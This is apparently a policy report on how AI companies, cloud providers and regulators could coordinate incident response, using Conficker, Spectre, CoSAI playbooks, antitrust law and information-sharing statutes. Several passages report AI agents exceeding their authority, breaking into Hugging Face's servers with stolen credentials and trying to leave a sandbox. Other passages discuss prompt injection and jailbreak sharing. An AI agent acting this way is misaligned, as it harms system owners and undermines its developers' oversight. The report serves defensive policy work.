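Internet companies have run much larger joint responses than this, including one against Conficker. Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, and it began infecting Windows machines in November 2008. Microsoft had released a patch a few weeks earlier, but many people had not installed it. The infected machines formed a botnet, a network to which the worm's unknown author could send instructions. Each day, every machine generated the same new list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions,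 so the author had to register only one address to control the botnet.

Researchers worked out the formula behind the list, which let them register the addresses first. Piscitello (2010) recounts in *Conficker Summary and Review* that one small firm, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 a day at its own expense. Other companies contributed money, but this couldn't last. On 3 February 2009, Microsoft, researchers, the FBI and the registries (the companies that manage endings such as .com and .org) met in Atlanta with ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names. The registries agreed to block the addresses themselves, and ICANN waived its fees. The participants became known as the Conficker Working Group.

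The worm's author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, spread over more than 100 country domain endings. The group had less than three weeks to organise. ICANN had never tried to reach all the country registries in an emergency and had to work with whatever contacts it could find. One registry accused ICANN of making threats. Some wanted a court order, and a few said blocking the addresses would break their national rules. Most cooperated, and the group blocked all the addresses due on 1 April.

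The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, judges that the working group succeeded in keeping the worm's author from controlling the botnet. That verdict is largely the group's own, because the study draws on interviews with 15 members, and core members reviewed the draft and helped write its recommendations. Nobody can know what the worm's author would have done without the group. Blocking addresses also did not cut off control completely. In March the group missed a few addresses, and some machines updated to the new version. That version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, and the worm's author used that route on 8 April.

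The group failed at recovery. At least five million computers remained infected, and members described the clean-up with phrases such as "absolute failure". Their contacts with internet service providers, which could have helped infected customers, were scattered and informal. Cleaning the computers was not a central goal at the start, and some members thought it impossible. Everyone involved could agree to block an address, but no one had the authority or the money to repair millions of other people's computers.

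The group also left people out, mostly by accident. Members joined through personal connections, and one researcher who arrived more than a month late recalled that "nobody invited us". The US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, joined the mailing list only in mid-March, although researchers had recognised the threat by January. But by late March the list had grown to at least 300 people, too many to make decisions, and some members suspected that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into subgroups, with about a dozen people making the main decisions.

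Several of these experiences support the eight-step method. The members stored their data at Georgia Tech, which the competing firms regarded as fairly neutral, under agreements on access. A Microsoft employee led the group informally, followed by an employee of the registry company Neustar, and neither could give orders. This kept rivals together, but volunteers with full-time jobs made mistakes that nobody had time to catch. A few interviewees thought a small paid staff might have prevented some of the errors, though others doubted it. The study recommends hiring two or three people. The most common regret was not preparing for a long effort.

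A few large cloud providers and hosting platforms can block many users at once, which gives AI companies some equivalent of the registries. But the Conficker group could calculate each day's addresses in advance, and nobody can do that for an agent that chooses its own route. An AI response would therefore rely more on fast calls between companies.

### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in modern processors that could let one program read another's memory, including passwords. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, told Intel about them in June 2017. The team normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw, but it extended the deadline to 9 January 2018 because the fixes needed so much coordination. In a letter to Congress, Intel (2018) said that a core group first developed the fixes. Intel then gave selected customers, including computer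 makers and cloud providers, the information they needed to test and install them.

The embargo ended six days early. According to SecurityWeek, outside experts had worked out that operating system developers were preparing patches for what looked like a serious processor flaw. Manion notes that public information began to appear in November, and doubts that a case this big could have stayed secret for long. Limiting the number of people who knew did not prevent the leak, because the companies had to develop some of the fixes in public.

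Manion still calls the process "reasonably successful". Intel and its rivals AMD and Arm cooperated, and large service providers applied updates that protected many users at once. Intel knew of no attack that had used the flaws before publication. But the rush at the end led to bad patches. Some Intel updates made computers unstable, and one early Windows fix let any user take complete control of the machine.

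Smaller cloud providers had received no warning. Like Amazon and Google, they rented machines to strangers, so their customers faced the same danger. Manion counts shared hosting among the systems at greatest risk. Data Center Dynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre* reports that the French host Scaleway contacted two other providers, Packet and OVH, and they set up a shared chat channel to exchange news of fixes. More than 25 providers pooled information this way, according to Digital Journal.

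Governments were also left out. Intel had planned to brief them shortly before 9 January, but the leak came first, and both CERT/CC and US-CERT learned of the flaws from the news. Senator John Thune said at a hearing that only IBM reported having contacted the US government earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*. Some Intel customers heard before the US government. Senator Bill Nelson complained, in remarks quoted by Bay News 9 (2018), that Intel had been telling customers, some of them Chinese, for seven months. That was an exaggeration, since Intel's letter says customers heard only once the fixes were well advanced.

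Intel defended the short list by arguing that telling more companies would not have sped up the fixes and would have made a leak more likely. This is a fair reason to keep the technical details from a power company, which can't rewrite a processor's code, but a weaker reason to give it no warning at all, because companies also need time to test a patch and schedule staff. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* quotes a later letter in which Thune and Representative Greg Walden made this point, writing that late notice to companies that must test patches extensively could "significantly increase the risks".

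Manion would have included more vendors and told governments sooner. His own organisation was among those left out, so he has some interest in this view, but his experience also supports it. Over 30 years he knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had notified.

For an AI flaw, the companies could share details of the attack only among the developers and give everyone else who must act a few days' notice of the disclosure date and the likely countermeasure. Even a few days might not have been enough in 2018. A Microsoft programme gives qualified governments five days' notice of disclosures, but the leak that year came six days before the planned date.

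### Simon's case for a common procedure

Both groups made up much of their procedure during the crisis. In his September paper *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) argues that AI companies should write a common procedure by consensus. Simon works in security at Microsoft and previously studied how people communicate in disasters. He sees the attack on Hugging Face and the agents' use of the German wiki as failures of coordination among the responsible organisations as well as among the agents. OpenAI has since proposed its own rules for disclosing such behaviour, but he points out that one company's rules are not a standard adopted by everyone involved in an incident.

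Simon's model comes from emergency services. When social media increased the number of channels and participants in a disaster, independent responders agreed on a standard operating procedure for using it. Israeli and Jordanian responders also worked on a joint procedure and practised together in a simulated earthquake. For AI, Simon wants developers, cloud providers and regulators to agree on a definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of evidence, and terms on which independent investigators can see that evidence. He has argued elsewhere that large cyberattacks on states also need a designated coordinating authority.

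The Conficker and Spectre cases support the general idea. ICANN could have reached the country registries sooner with a tested contact list, and an agreed order of notification might have included the smaller cloud providers. But Simon offers no draft procedure, and the comparison with disaster response is imperfect. Rescue workers on both sides of a border want to find survivors, and neither side is at fault for an earthquake. An AI company whose agents broke into someone's servers could lose customers by admitting it, so it has reasons to resist a common evidence rule. If the procedure needs everyone's consent, that company can also weaken the rule.

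The companies could begin with the parts that take little effort: contacts, severity levels, a standard embargo text and a yearly exercise. Independent access to evidence will take longer and may need pressure from customers or regulators. The drafting group should include hosting platforms and the organisations that agents break into, as well as the developers, cloud providers and regulators that Simon names. Hugging Face and Services Australia know better than most developers what a useful first notice would have contained.

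## What do standards bodies and conferences add?

Standards bodies have already drafted parts of the common procedure that Simon wants, and conferences have helped start and spread that work. Both are useful before or after an incident. A committee can settle what to call an event and what a report should contain, but it can't search the logs or switch off the system during one.

A shared severity scale would prevent companies from misreading each other's ratings. For example, if a cloud provider ranks its worst incidents as 1 and a developer ranks its worst as 5, the developer's staff may think a "severity 2" incident reported by the provider is minor and delay their response.

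### CoSAI's framework for AI incidents

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has some of the most detailed guidance. It is a project of OASIS Open, a consortium that publishes technical standards, and its founders launched it in 2024 at the Aspen Security Forum, a conference on security policy. Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the founders. Meta became a sponsor in February 2026 (CoSAI, 2026), so all six members of the Frontier Model Forum have now joined, alongside security firms and businesses such as PayPal. CoSAI's membership is more varied than the Forum allows, and it includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have not joined the Open Secure AI Alliance.

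CoSAI has four workstreams, which cover the software supply chain, preparing defenders, managing risk and the secure design of agents. The workstream on preparing defenders wrote the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which is guidance rather than a formal standard. Most of it adapts NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents. For example, one table divides the work among an incident commander, engineers, lawyers and communications staff. When a model needs to go offline, an engineer takes it down, the commander is accountable, the lawyers advise and the communications staff are kept informed.

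All four roles are within one company. The editors also briefly divide duties between AI suppliers and users, and advise writing each party's role in an incident into contracts. They let each organisation set its own severity levels, so the cloud provider and the developer could both follow the framework and still misunderstand each other.

The framework's six sample playbooks are more original. They use CACAO, an OASIS format for writing a response as a series of steps that security software can carry out. In the sample for prompt injection, the software looks for hidden instructions in the user's message, in documents the model retrieves and in the agent's configuration. If it finds them in a message, it suspends the session and calls in a person. If it finds them in a document, it filters or downgrades the document. If the configuration has been tampered with, it takes the agent offline.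 In each case it then alerts the security staff and logs the incident.

A company could send such a file to a partner to run on the partner's own systems. CACAO lets the sender sign the file, attach a Traffic Light Protocol label and later revoke a faulty version. But the prompt injection sample doesn't follow the format. It uses a "decision" step and an "incident-response" playbook type, neither of which appears in the framework's own lists of what CACAO allows. Software that applies the standard strictly might reject the file, so probably nobody had tried to run it before publication.

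The list of what an AI system's logs should record may help companies more. It includes the time, the identity behind each action, the prompt and response, the model's version, the tools it called, and an identifier that follows a session across several systems. With these records, a deployer and a developer can find the same event in both companies' logs. These records would have helped Hugging Face less in July, because an intruder doesn't normally send its session identifier to the server it breaks into.

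CoSAI has since tried to settle who is responsible for what in *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026), which introduces a framework with five layers, from the business using the AI down to the company that trained the model, and gives every component exactly one owner. In its example, a prompt injection attack on a chatbot exposes personal data. The model's developer is responsible for the model's known weaknesses, the platform for its infrastructure, the application's builder for the guardrails, and the deployer for the rules on what data the chatbot could reach.

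This should shorten arguments about fault, and agreeing on it before signing a contract takes little effort. But the model leaves four companies each responsible for part of the problem and doesn't specify which one should lead the response. It also covers only companies in the supply chain, so an outsider such as Services Australia isn't assigned a layer.

### Harms outside CoSAI's scope

The scope statement at the back of CoSAI's framework limits it to security and excludes fairness, bias detection, safety, consumer privacy, misinformation, hallucinations, deepfakes and hateful or abusive content. Yet the framework's opening summary counts algorithmic bias and deepfakes as AI incidents and advises companies to keep a playbook for bias. All six sample playbooks concern attackers.

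Attackers may cause only a small share of AI incidents. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports an analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies. The share of attacks is surely higher now, because the figure predates ChatGPT and the spread of prompt injection, and companies can often keep attacks out of the news. Even so, CoSAI's samples would offer little help to a company whose chatbot encourages a user to hurt himself.

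The framework technically covers agents that exceed their instructions, under the heading "Rogue Agentic AI", but its example is an agent that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks". Nine months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A new edition should include a playbook for a developer that discovers its own agent in the server of an organization it has no relationship with, starting with how to contact that organization.

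The narrow scope makes coordination easier, because security teams share methods and a professional culture, and rivals can agree more easily on how to handle a stolen password than on what counts as a biased answer. But deployers have to look elsewhere for help with the incidents their customers are most likely to complain about.

### OWASP, FIRST and the evidence of use

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, offers one alternative. Its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security staff without deep knowledge of generative AI. The guide opens with real cases, including an Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer, which was a content failure rather than an attack. It then helps readers tell an AI incident from an ordinary cyber incident by checking each layer of the system in turn. A hospital with a small security team would do better to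 start with this guide, while a cloud provider with its own response centre would get more from CoSAI.

FIRST, the association behind the Traffic Light Protocol, also maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Neither was designed for AI, but response teams already use both every day. CoSAI's editors recommend FIRST for its standards on sharing signs of an attack and on coordinated disclosure.

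| Tool | What it settles in advance | What exists for AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Whether two companies mean the same thing | Categories from CoSAI, OWASP, NIST and the OECD | The categories differ |
| Severity levels | How fast to call, and whom | The Frontier Model Forum's provisional scale for cyber jailbreaks | No common scale for an agent's intrusion or for harm to a user |
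| Report format | What a notice contains | California's short form; STIX, an OASIS format for data about attacks | No agreed fields for notices between companies |
| Playbook | Who does what, in which order | CoSAI's six samples | Nothing for a company whose own agent is the intruder |

There is little evidence that companies use the guides written for AI. On its second anniversary, CoSAI (2026) listed its publications and announced that OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance had joined its technical steering committee, but gave no adoption figures. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quoted OWASP's guide in slides on responding to AI incidents. The quoted passage claims that no authoritative government body had defined an AI incident, although the EU and California had by then both defined serious ones in law. Raunak and Cihon left out both guides when they listed existing resources at NIST's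 workshop in May 2026.

Companies may be using the guides without saying so, since they have no reason to announce which playbook they followed. A survey of response teams would be an inexpensive way to find out.

### What conferences do

Conferences let responders meet before an incident. The Conficker group recruited through personal connections, and a security engineer will answer a late call sooner if she has met the caller. But people who can't afford the ticket or spare the time never join the network, and that probably includes people at many of the organisations on OpenAI's list of notices.

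Conferences also spread findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports that Carnegie Mellon's AI response team, which began work in 2023 for defence and national security organisations, presented its experience at an RSA Conference, a large security industry event. CoSAI published two research papers after its sessions at the 2026 event (*Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research*, 2026).

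Conferences would be a good place for joint exercises, because staff from many companies are already in one building. CoSAI's editors recommend discussing an invented incident every quarter, but with teams from one organisation. At a conference, a developer, a cloud provider and a hosting platform could spend an afternoon testing whether their emergency numbers work.

Conferences can turn discussion into guidance, and the workshop that NIST held on 14 May 2026 is an example. In its AI Action Plan, the US government had told NIST to work with industry to include AI in the standards and practices of incident response teams. NIST invited developers, responders, academics and officials to hear its plans, describe their own methods and point out gaps. The programme included talks, a panel and breakout sessions, but no exercise.

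Speakers drew the line between AI incidents and security incidents differently. Kumakaw, in *Expect the unexpected*, explained that Google separates cybersecurity incidents from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic. Google therefore counts hallucinations as AI incidents, but they are outside the scope of CoSAI, which has Google as a leading sponsor. Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, argued that misuse becomes a security incident whenever a model has guardrails that should have refused the request. He listed common data fields and "Naming Things" among the jobs for NIST.

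In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) reported that the Amazon cloud customers his team helps who handled incidents fastest had prepared better, rather than bought more tools or hired bigger teams. They were better prepared in the identities they give to software, the logs they set up in advance, and decisions about containment. Saul's employer sells services in all these areas, but the advice is sensible and fits what went wrong in July, when agents used stolen credentials.

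The results are meant to inform the guidance that NIST plans for its two categories of incident. NIST published its main incident guide in 2004 and revised it in 2012 and 2025 (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). At that pace the next edition would arrive in the 2030s. The agents of 2026 will be out of date long before then, so NIST should publish a supplement, which it can do much sooner.

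A conference cannot run a live response because it happens on a fixed date and its participants have no authority over each other's systems. Hugging Face, CrowdStrike and the Cloud Security Alliance all had speakers at the May workshop, and all three had a part in the July attack or its aftermath. These contacts may have helped afterwards, but Hugging Face did not learn from them whose agents were on its servers. OpenAI had no speaker at the workshop.

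### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

In November 2026, a group of experts formed much faster. An internal Claude model at Anthropic had found a new theoretical attack on lattice-based cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist future quantum computers. Two US standards rely on these methods, ML-KEM for setting up secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports that Anthropic sent the findings privately to several cryptographers on 16 November.

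Many cryptographers attended a workshop on lattices at MIT in mid-November. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that many of the same people appeared online as the Cryptography Incident Review Group over the weekend of 28 and 29 November. The group therefore formed after some researchers had seen the results but before Anthropic published them.

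A review group of cryptographers has 21 members, including Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, who serve in a personal capacity, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. Press accounts do not name anyone who convened the group. Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer who drew attention to its website, said it was independent of the company. The group advises on how to disclose a cryptographic break, communicate with those affected and plan for resilience. It has no authority to delay a paper, inspect a company's models or order anyone to change their encryption.

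On 30 November, the day Anthropic published, the group released its assessment. It found that using the attack on either standard would take far more computing than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports the group's estimate of the quantum operations needed as a number with at least 302 digits. The group expected others to improve the attack, and it advised organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant encryption, combine methods based on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace an algorithm quickly. Cloudflare's researchers also judged that the attack was far beyond existing hardware, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

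The group gave companies a reliable answer on the day they needed one, which is valuable because a model can produce such claims faster than people can check them. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's Mythos Preview took about a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming the method.

The secrecy worked less well. Rumours appeared in the press from 26 November, and the next day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major result was coming. The group then put up a website containing only the words "Forthcoming statement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography's Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026). Weis linked to it without explanation, and people assumed the worst. In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) blames breathless commentary,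 but the commentators had no other information. One sentence saying that no system in use was in danger would have revealed little and calmed most of them.

AI companies could copy this arrangement for other claims that take expertise to judge, such as a report that a new model can help make a pathogen. Outside specialists would read the draft in confidence and publish their verdict with it. The arrangement would be much less useful during an attack. The cryptographers had two weeks to review a finished paper, and the company wanted them to read it. Reviewers of a break-in by an AI agent would need logs that the company may not want to share.

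### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

CoSAI and the cryptographers can only advise, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body that might do more than advise. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the work was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described the body as following the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects them and fines those that break the rules. Most brokers that deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

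At least at first, membership in the Standards Authority would be voluntary and no government body would supervise it. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which summarises reporting by The Information, the companies wanted federal oversight, but the partnership stalled. The White House had told them to find consensus within the industry first. They hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early 2027. In September, the name and the choice of leaders were still tentative.

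The Authority would write guidelines for reporting safety and security problems. It would also set qualifications for independent auditors, support outside testing of models before release, and define what the companies' voluntary safety promises mean. The planners were still debating whether it should test models itself. The reported plan includes no emergency contact point and no duty to warn a victim. The guidelines could still help if they set a deadline for telling a system's owner that an agent has entered it, a deadline that the SAFE draft leaves vague.

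Another problem with the plan is that large companies would write rules for smaller ones. A hypothetical $1 million audit would be a trivial expense for Google but could use up the money a start-up needs to employ several engineers. Membership may be formally voluntary, but if big customers or insurers begin to ask for the Authority's approval, small developers will have to follow rules they had no part in writing. The founders could also write rules that suit their own products. For example, they could treat the release of model weights as a risk in itself, which would burden competitors that give their models away.

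Supporters can fairly reply that these three companies know the most about agents that escape, because they built some of them, and that smaller developers with capable models can cause the same harm. FINRA deals with part of the problem by reserving board seats for small firms. The Authority could do the same, add seats for hosting platforms and deployers, and base its requirements on what a model can do instead of who made it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that such design choices will decide whether a body like this works.

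Incident reporting should be the easiest rule for small companies to follow, since a short notice costs almost nothing to send. The rule would be more useful if the Authority and SAFE agreed on a single form. Otherwise, a business that uses both a Google model and an open one might have to report the same incident in two different ways.

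## Why would competitors cooperate, and does the law let them?

A common form would make reports easier to send, but companies also need a reason to send them. Suppose two rival developers each discover a new jailbreak every month. Telling the other firm costs the finder, say, $20,000 in staff time, legal risk and lost advantage. The warning is worth $30,000 to the other firm, because it can fix its own model before anyone tries the jailbreak on it.

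| | Firm B shares | Firm B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A shares | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 2, B gains 3 |
| Firm A withholds | A gains 3, B loses 2 | Neither gains anything |

A ends the month better off by 2 if it withholds, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both withhold and get nothing, though each would have gained 1 if both had shared.

Repetition can change this. Suppose the firms face the same choice every month, and each permanently stops sharing with a partner that withholds. A firm that always shares gains 1 a month, while a firm that withholds gains 3 once and nothing afterwards. If a firm values next month's gain at a fraction d of this month's, steady sharing is worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d). This reaches 3 when d is two-thirds, so firms at least that patient will keep sharing. If d is only one-half, steady sharing is worth 2, so the firm will withhold.

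The two-thirds threshold is what a firm loses by sharing (2) divided by what the recipient gains (3). If fear of a lawsuit raised the loss to 2.7, firms would have to value next month at least 90% as much as this one to keep sharing. If the loss rose above 3, no amount of patience would be enough. Legal protection that cut the loss to 1 would lower the threshold to one-third.

Shutting out a firm that withholds findings works only if its partners notice, and nobody outside a company knows which jailbreaks its testers have found. If the partner has a one-in-ten chance of noticing each month, the threshold rises from 67% to about 95%. Reciprocity therefore encourages sharing less than the simple example suggests, particularly when a discovery is embarrassing and leaves no trace outside the company.

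Exclusion also requires a closed group, because a public warning reaches firms that never contribute. This justifies the Frontier Model Forum's restricted membership better than the fear of leaks alone. In theory, a larger group makes sharing more attractive. If a firm still loses 2 by disclosing and each of five other members gains 3, a firm in a group of six gains 13 a month when everyone shares, while a firm that withholds gains 15 once. But each new member could leak information and may be another competitor, so the loss from disclosing would not stay at 2.

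Economists studied this problem for ordinary cybersecurity two decades ago. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) showed that sharing lets each firm reach a given level of security for less money, but that without an added incentive each firm will try to rely on the others' spending. In its model, firms that share also cut their own security budgets, so sharing can leave them less secure. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) found instead that sharing and spending reinforce each other, and that sharing is worth more when the firms' products are close substitutes. Frontier AI developers sell close substitutes, and a jailbreak often works on several of their products. But if the 2003 analysis fits these developers better, they may be testing less because they count on each other's findings. Figures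 on their testing budgets would help settle which analysis fits.

The benefits also spread beyond the group. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that much of the benefit of a firm's security goes to its partners and the rest of the sector. He concludes that the government should reward good security with contracts, insurance support and protection from lawsuits. Companies like his members would receive these rewards, but his point about spillovers is standard economics.

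### What antitrust law allows

Rivals who meet privately to exchange information can attract the attention of antitrust authorities, who look for agreements to raise prices or limit output. In April 2014 the US Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a joint policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information. According to an article by lawyers on Mondaq, the statement said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. This assurance covers technical material, such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, but not information about prices, output, costs, customers or strategic plans.

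A warning that an agent is using stolen tokens from a particular server fits this description easily. Information about the pace of development, the abilities of unreleased models or release dates does not, because it bears on what companies will sell and when. A company may delay its own model for safety reasons, but an agreement among competitors to slow down is much closer to a cartel.

The "capabilities of concern" that Forum members may share are closer to that line. A developer could describe a new hacking ability, and how to test for it, without saying when it plans to release the model. Lawyers would probably approve the description but remove any mention of the release.

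In September 2026 several current and former officials responded to suggestions that AI companies need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies could use the two together to keep out smaller ones. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products and that AI was not exempt from them. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the DOJ's antitrust division, said that genuine work on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, agreed that the existing framework was adequate and offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. The DOJ is reportedly considering new guidance.

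Kanter is probably right about warnings of incidents. Companies may still hesitate, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did over distillation, but they can ask the DOJ for a business review. A company describes a planned arrangement, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. The answer does not bind courts, and competitors and customers can still sue for triple damages under US law, although Mondaq notes that judges may find the agencies' view persuasive. The department normally publishes the request with its answer, so a review of the Forum's agreement could show outsiders how its confidentiality rules work. That may be one reason for members to avoid a review.

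EU competition law has no special exemption for sharing threat information. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, except those that bring benefits consumers share in, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they qualify. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires member states to let organisations exchange security information voluntarily, including about near misses, but it leaves competition law in force. European companies therefore have firm grounds for exchanging the details of a break-in by an AI agent, but an agreement to delay releases would have to meet the conditions of the Article 101 exception.

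### Protection from lawsuits

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further than the policy statement because it changes the law. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to dismiss suits against private companies for sharing or receiving "cyber threat indicators" in line with the Act. The Act also exempts such exchanges between companies from antitrust law.

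Congress limited the exemption. The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* section excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, and exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or "future competitive planning". The exclusion of customer lists matters for plans to pool suspicious accounts from several AI providers. Sharing a handful of accounts tied to one attacker would probably be safe, but pooling every customer who had made one odd request would look much more like exchanging a customer list.

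The Act also does not entitle a company that receives one indicator to the next, so a group can stop sending alerts to a member that never contributes, which is the sanction in the two-firm example. But the ban on boycotts still applies, so a group would take a legal risk if it shut out a small developer for being a competitor.

The immunity covers only sharing, so it would not protect a company from a lawsuit over the incident itself. If OpenAI had warned Hugging Face in June, Hugging Face could still have sued over the break-in, though not over the warning. Telling the federal government carries a further risk. The U.S. Code stops federal, state and local authorities from regulating a company's "lawful activities" using indicators it gave the federal government, but hacking someone's server is not obviously a lawful activity. Federal agencies may also use the indicators to investigate certain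 crimes, including offences under the main US computer-hacking statute. That statute generally requires intent, so a prosecution over an agent's unplanned intrusion would be difficult, but a company's lawyers would still raise the possibility.

The Act permits some sharing that its liability protection does not cover, according to guidance from two federal departments, CISA's *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance April 2024 Update* (2024). (CISA here is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, not the Act, which has the same initials.) A company might therefore share something lawfully and still have to defend itself in court.

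### An Act with an expiry date

The Act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again in early 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). A law signed on 3 February 2026 renewed it retroactively through September (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap measure has since extended it to 11 December 2026.

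The House voted 216 to 212 to renew the Act for a decade as part of its annual defence bill, but the Senate's draft does not include the renewal, according to The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has promised to block any renewal that does not also bar the agency from countering online disinformation. By mid-November, after the midterm elections, the defence bill's future was uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

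It is hard to say how much the lapses reduced sharing. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) quotes Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, who says that some organisations stopped sharing threat information entirely until the protection returned, but he gives no names or numbers. Retroactive protection helps companies that kept sharing, but they could not have counted on it at the time.

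The two-firm example shows why short renewals could discourage sharing even without a lapse. Suppose a firm values next month at 80% of this one, which is enough to keep it sharing. If it also sees a one-in-five chance that its lawyers will end the arrangement before then, that value falls to 64%, just below the threshold for sharing.

### AI flaws and near misses

Congress wrote the Act for attacks on computer systems. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator is information needed to describe or identify, for example, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the actual or potential harm from an incident. A security control protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. The table applies these definitions to AI, and courts could rule either way on the uncertain entries.

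| What a company wants to share | Does the definition cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Server names and stolen tokens from an agent's break-in | Yes | They identify a threat, and the threat need not come from a person |
| A prompt injection that makes an assistant send out private files | Yes | It is a method of defeating a security control |
| An agent's failed attempt to leave its sandbox | Probably | A vulnerability counts even if nobody has exploited it |
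| A jailbreak that produces working attack code | Uncertain | The safeguard protects other people's systems, not the model's own |
| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a pathogen | Probably not | The safeguard protects people, not computers |
| Signs of covert distillation | Uncertain | The Act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer's terms of service |
| A chatbot that encourages a user to hurt himself | No | Nobody is threatening a computer system |

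The Act therefore covers near misses better than many reporting laws do, if they concern security. Its protection is weak for dangerous biology, one of the Forum's main concerns, and absent for the harms that deployers hear about most. Forum members who exchange jailbreaks related to biology presumably rely on their own contract and ordinary antitrust law.

Clinton wants Congress to extend this protection explicitly to model vulnerabilities, jailbreak techniques and attempts to poison training data. The House bill would add a definition of AI and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. That may not settle whether a biological jailbreak counts as an indicator. Clinton's proposal seems worthwhile for technical details, since a company gains little from hiding a jailbreak that also works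 on its competitors' models. But it should not give companies immunity for harm a jailbreak has already caused.

The Act does not cover general conversation either, such as a meeting to plan who would shut down what in an AI emergency. Companies that run critical infrastructure used to have legal cover for such meetings with officials through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2006 and exempted it from the law that normally opens federal advisory committees to the public, so that companies and officials could talk frankly. Companies lost that cover when the department abolished CIPAC in March 2025. The department later replaced it with a body called ANCHOR-CI. Any AI company that joins should find out whether the new body's meetings have the same exemption before discussing a weakness there.

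### Trade secrets, personal data and legal privilege

Even with immunity from lawsuits, a company has reasons to edit what it shares. A trade secret keeps its legal protection only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under the Act, giving an indicator to the federal government does not waive that protection, and the indicator is exempt from freedom of information requests. The no-waiver clause does not mention sharing with competitors, so companies need a confidentiality agreement for that. The Act also leaves existing contracts in force, so a cloud provider that has promised a customer secrecy may need the customer's consent before sharing anything about that customer's machines.

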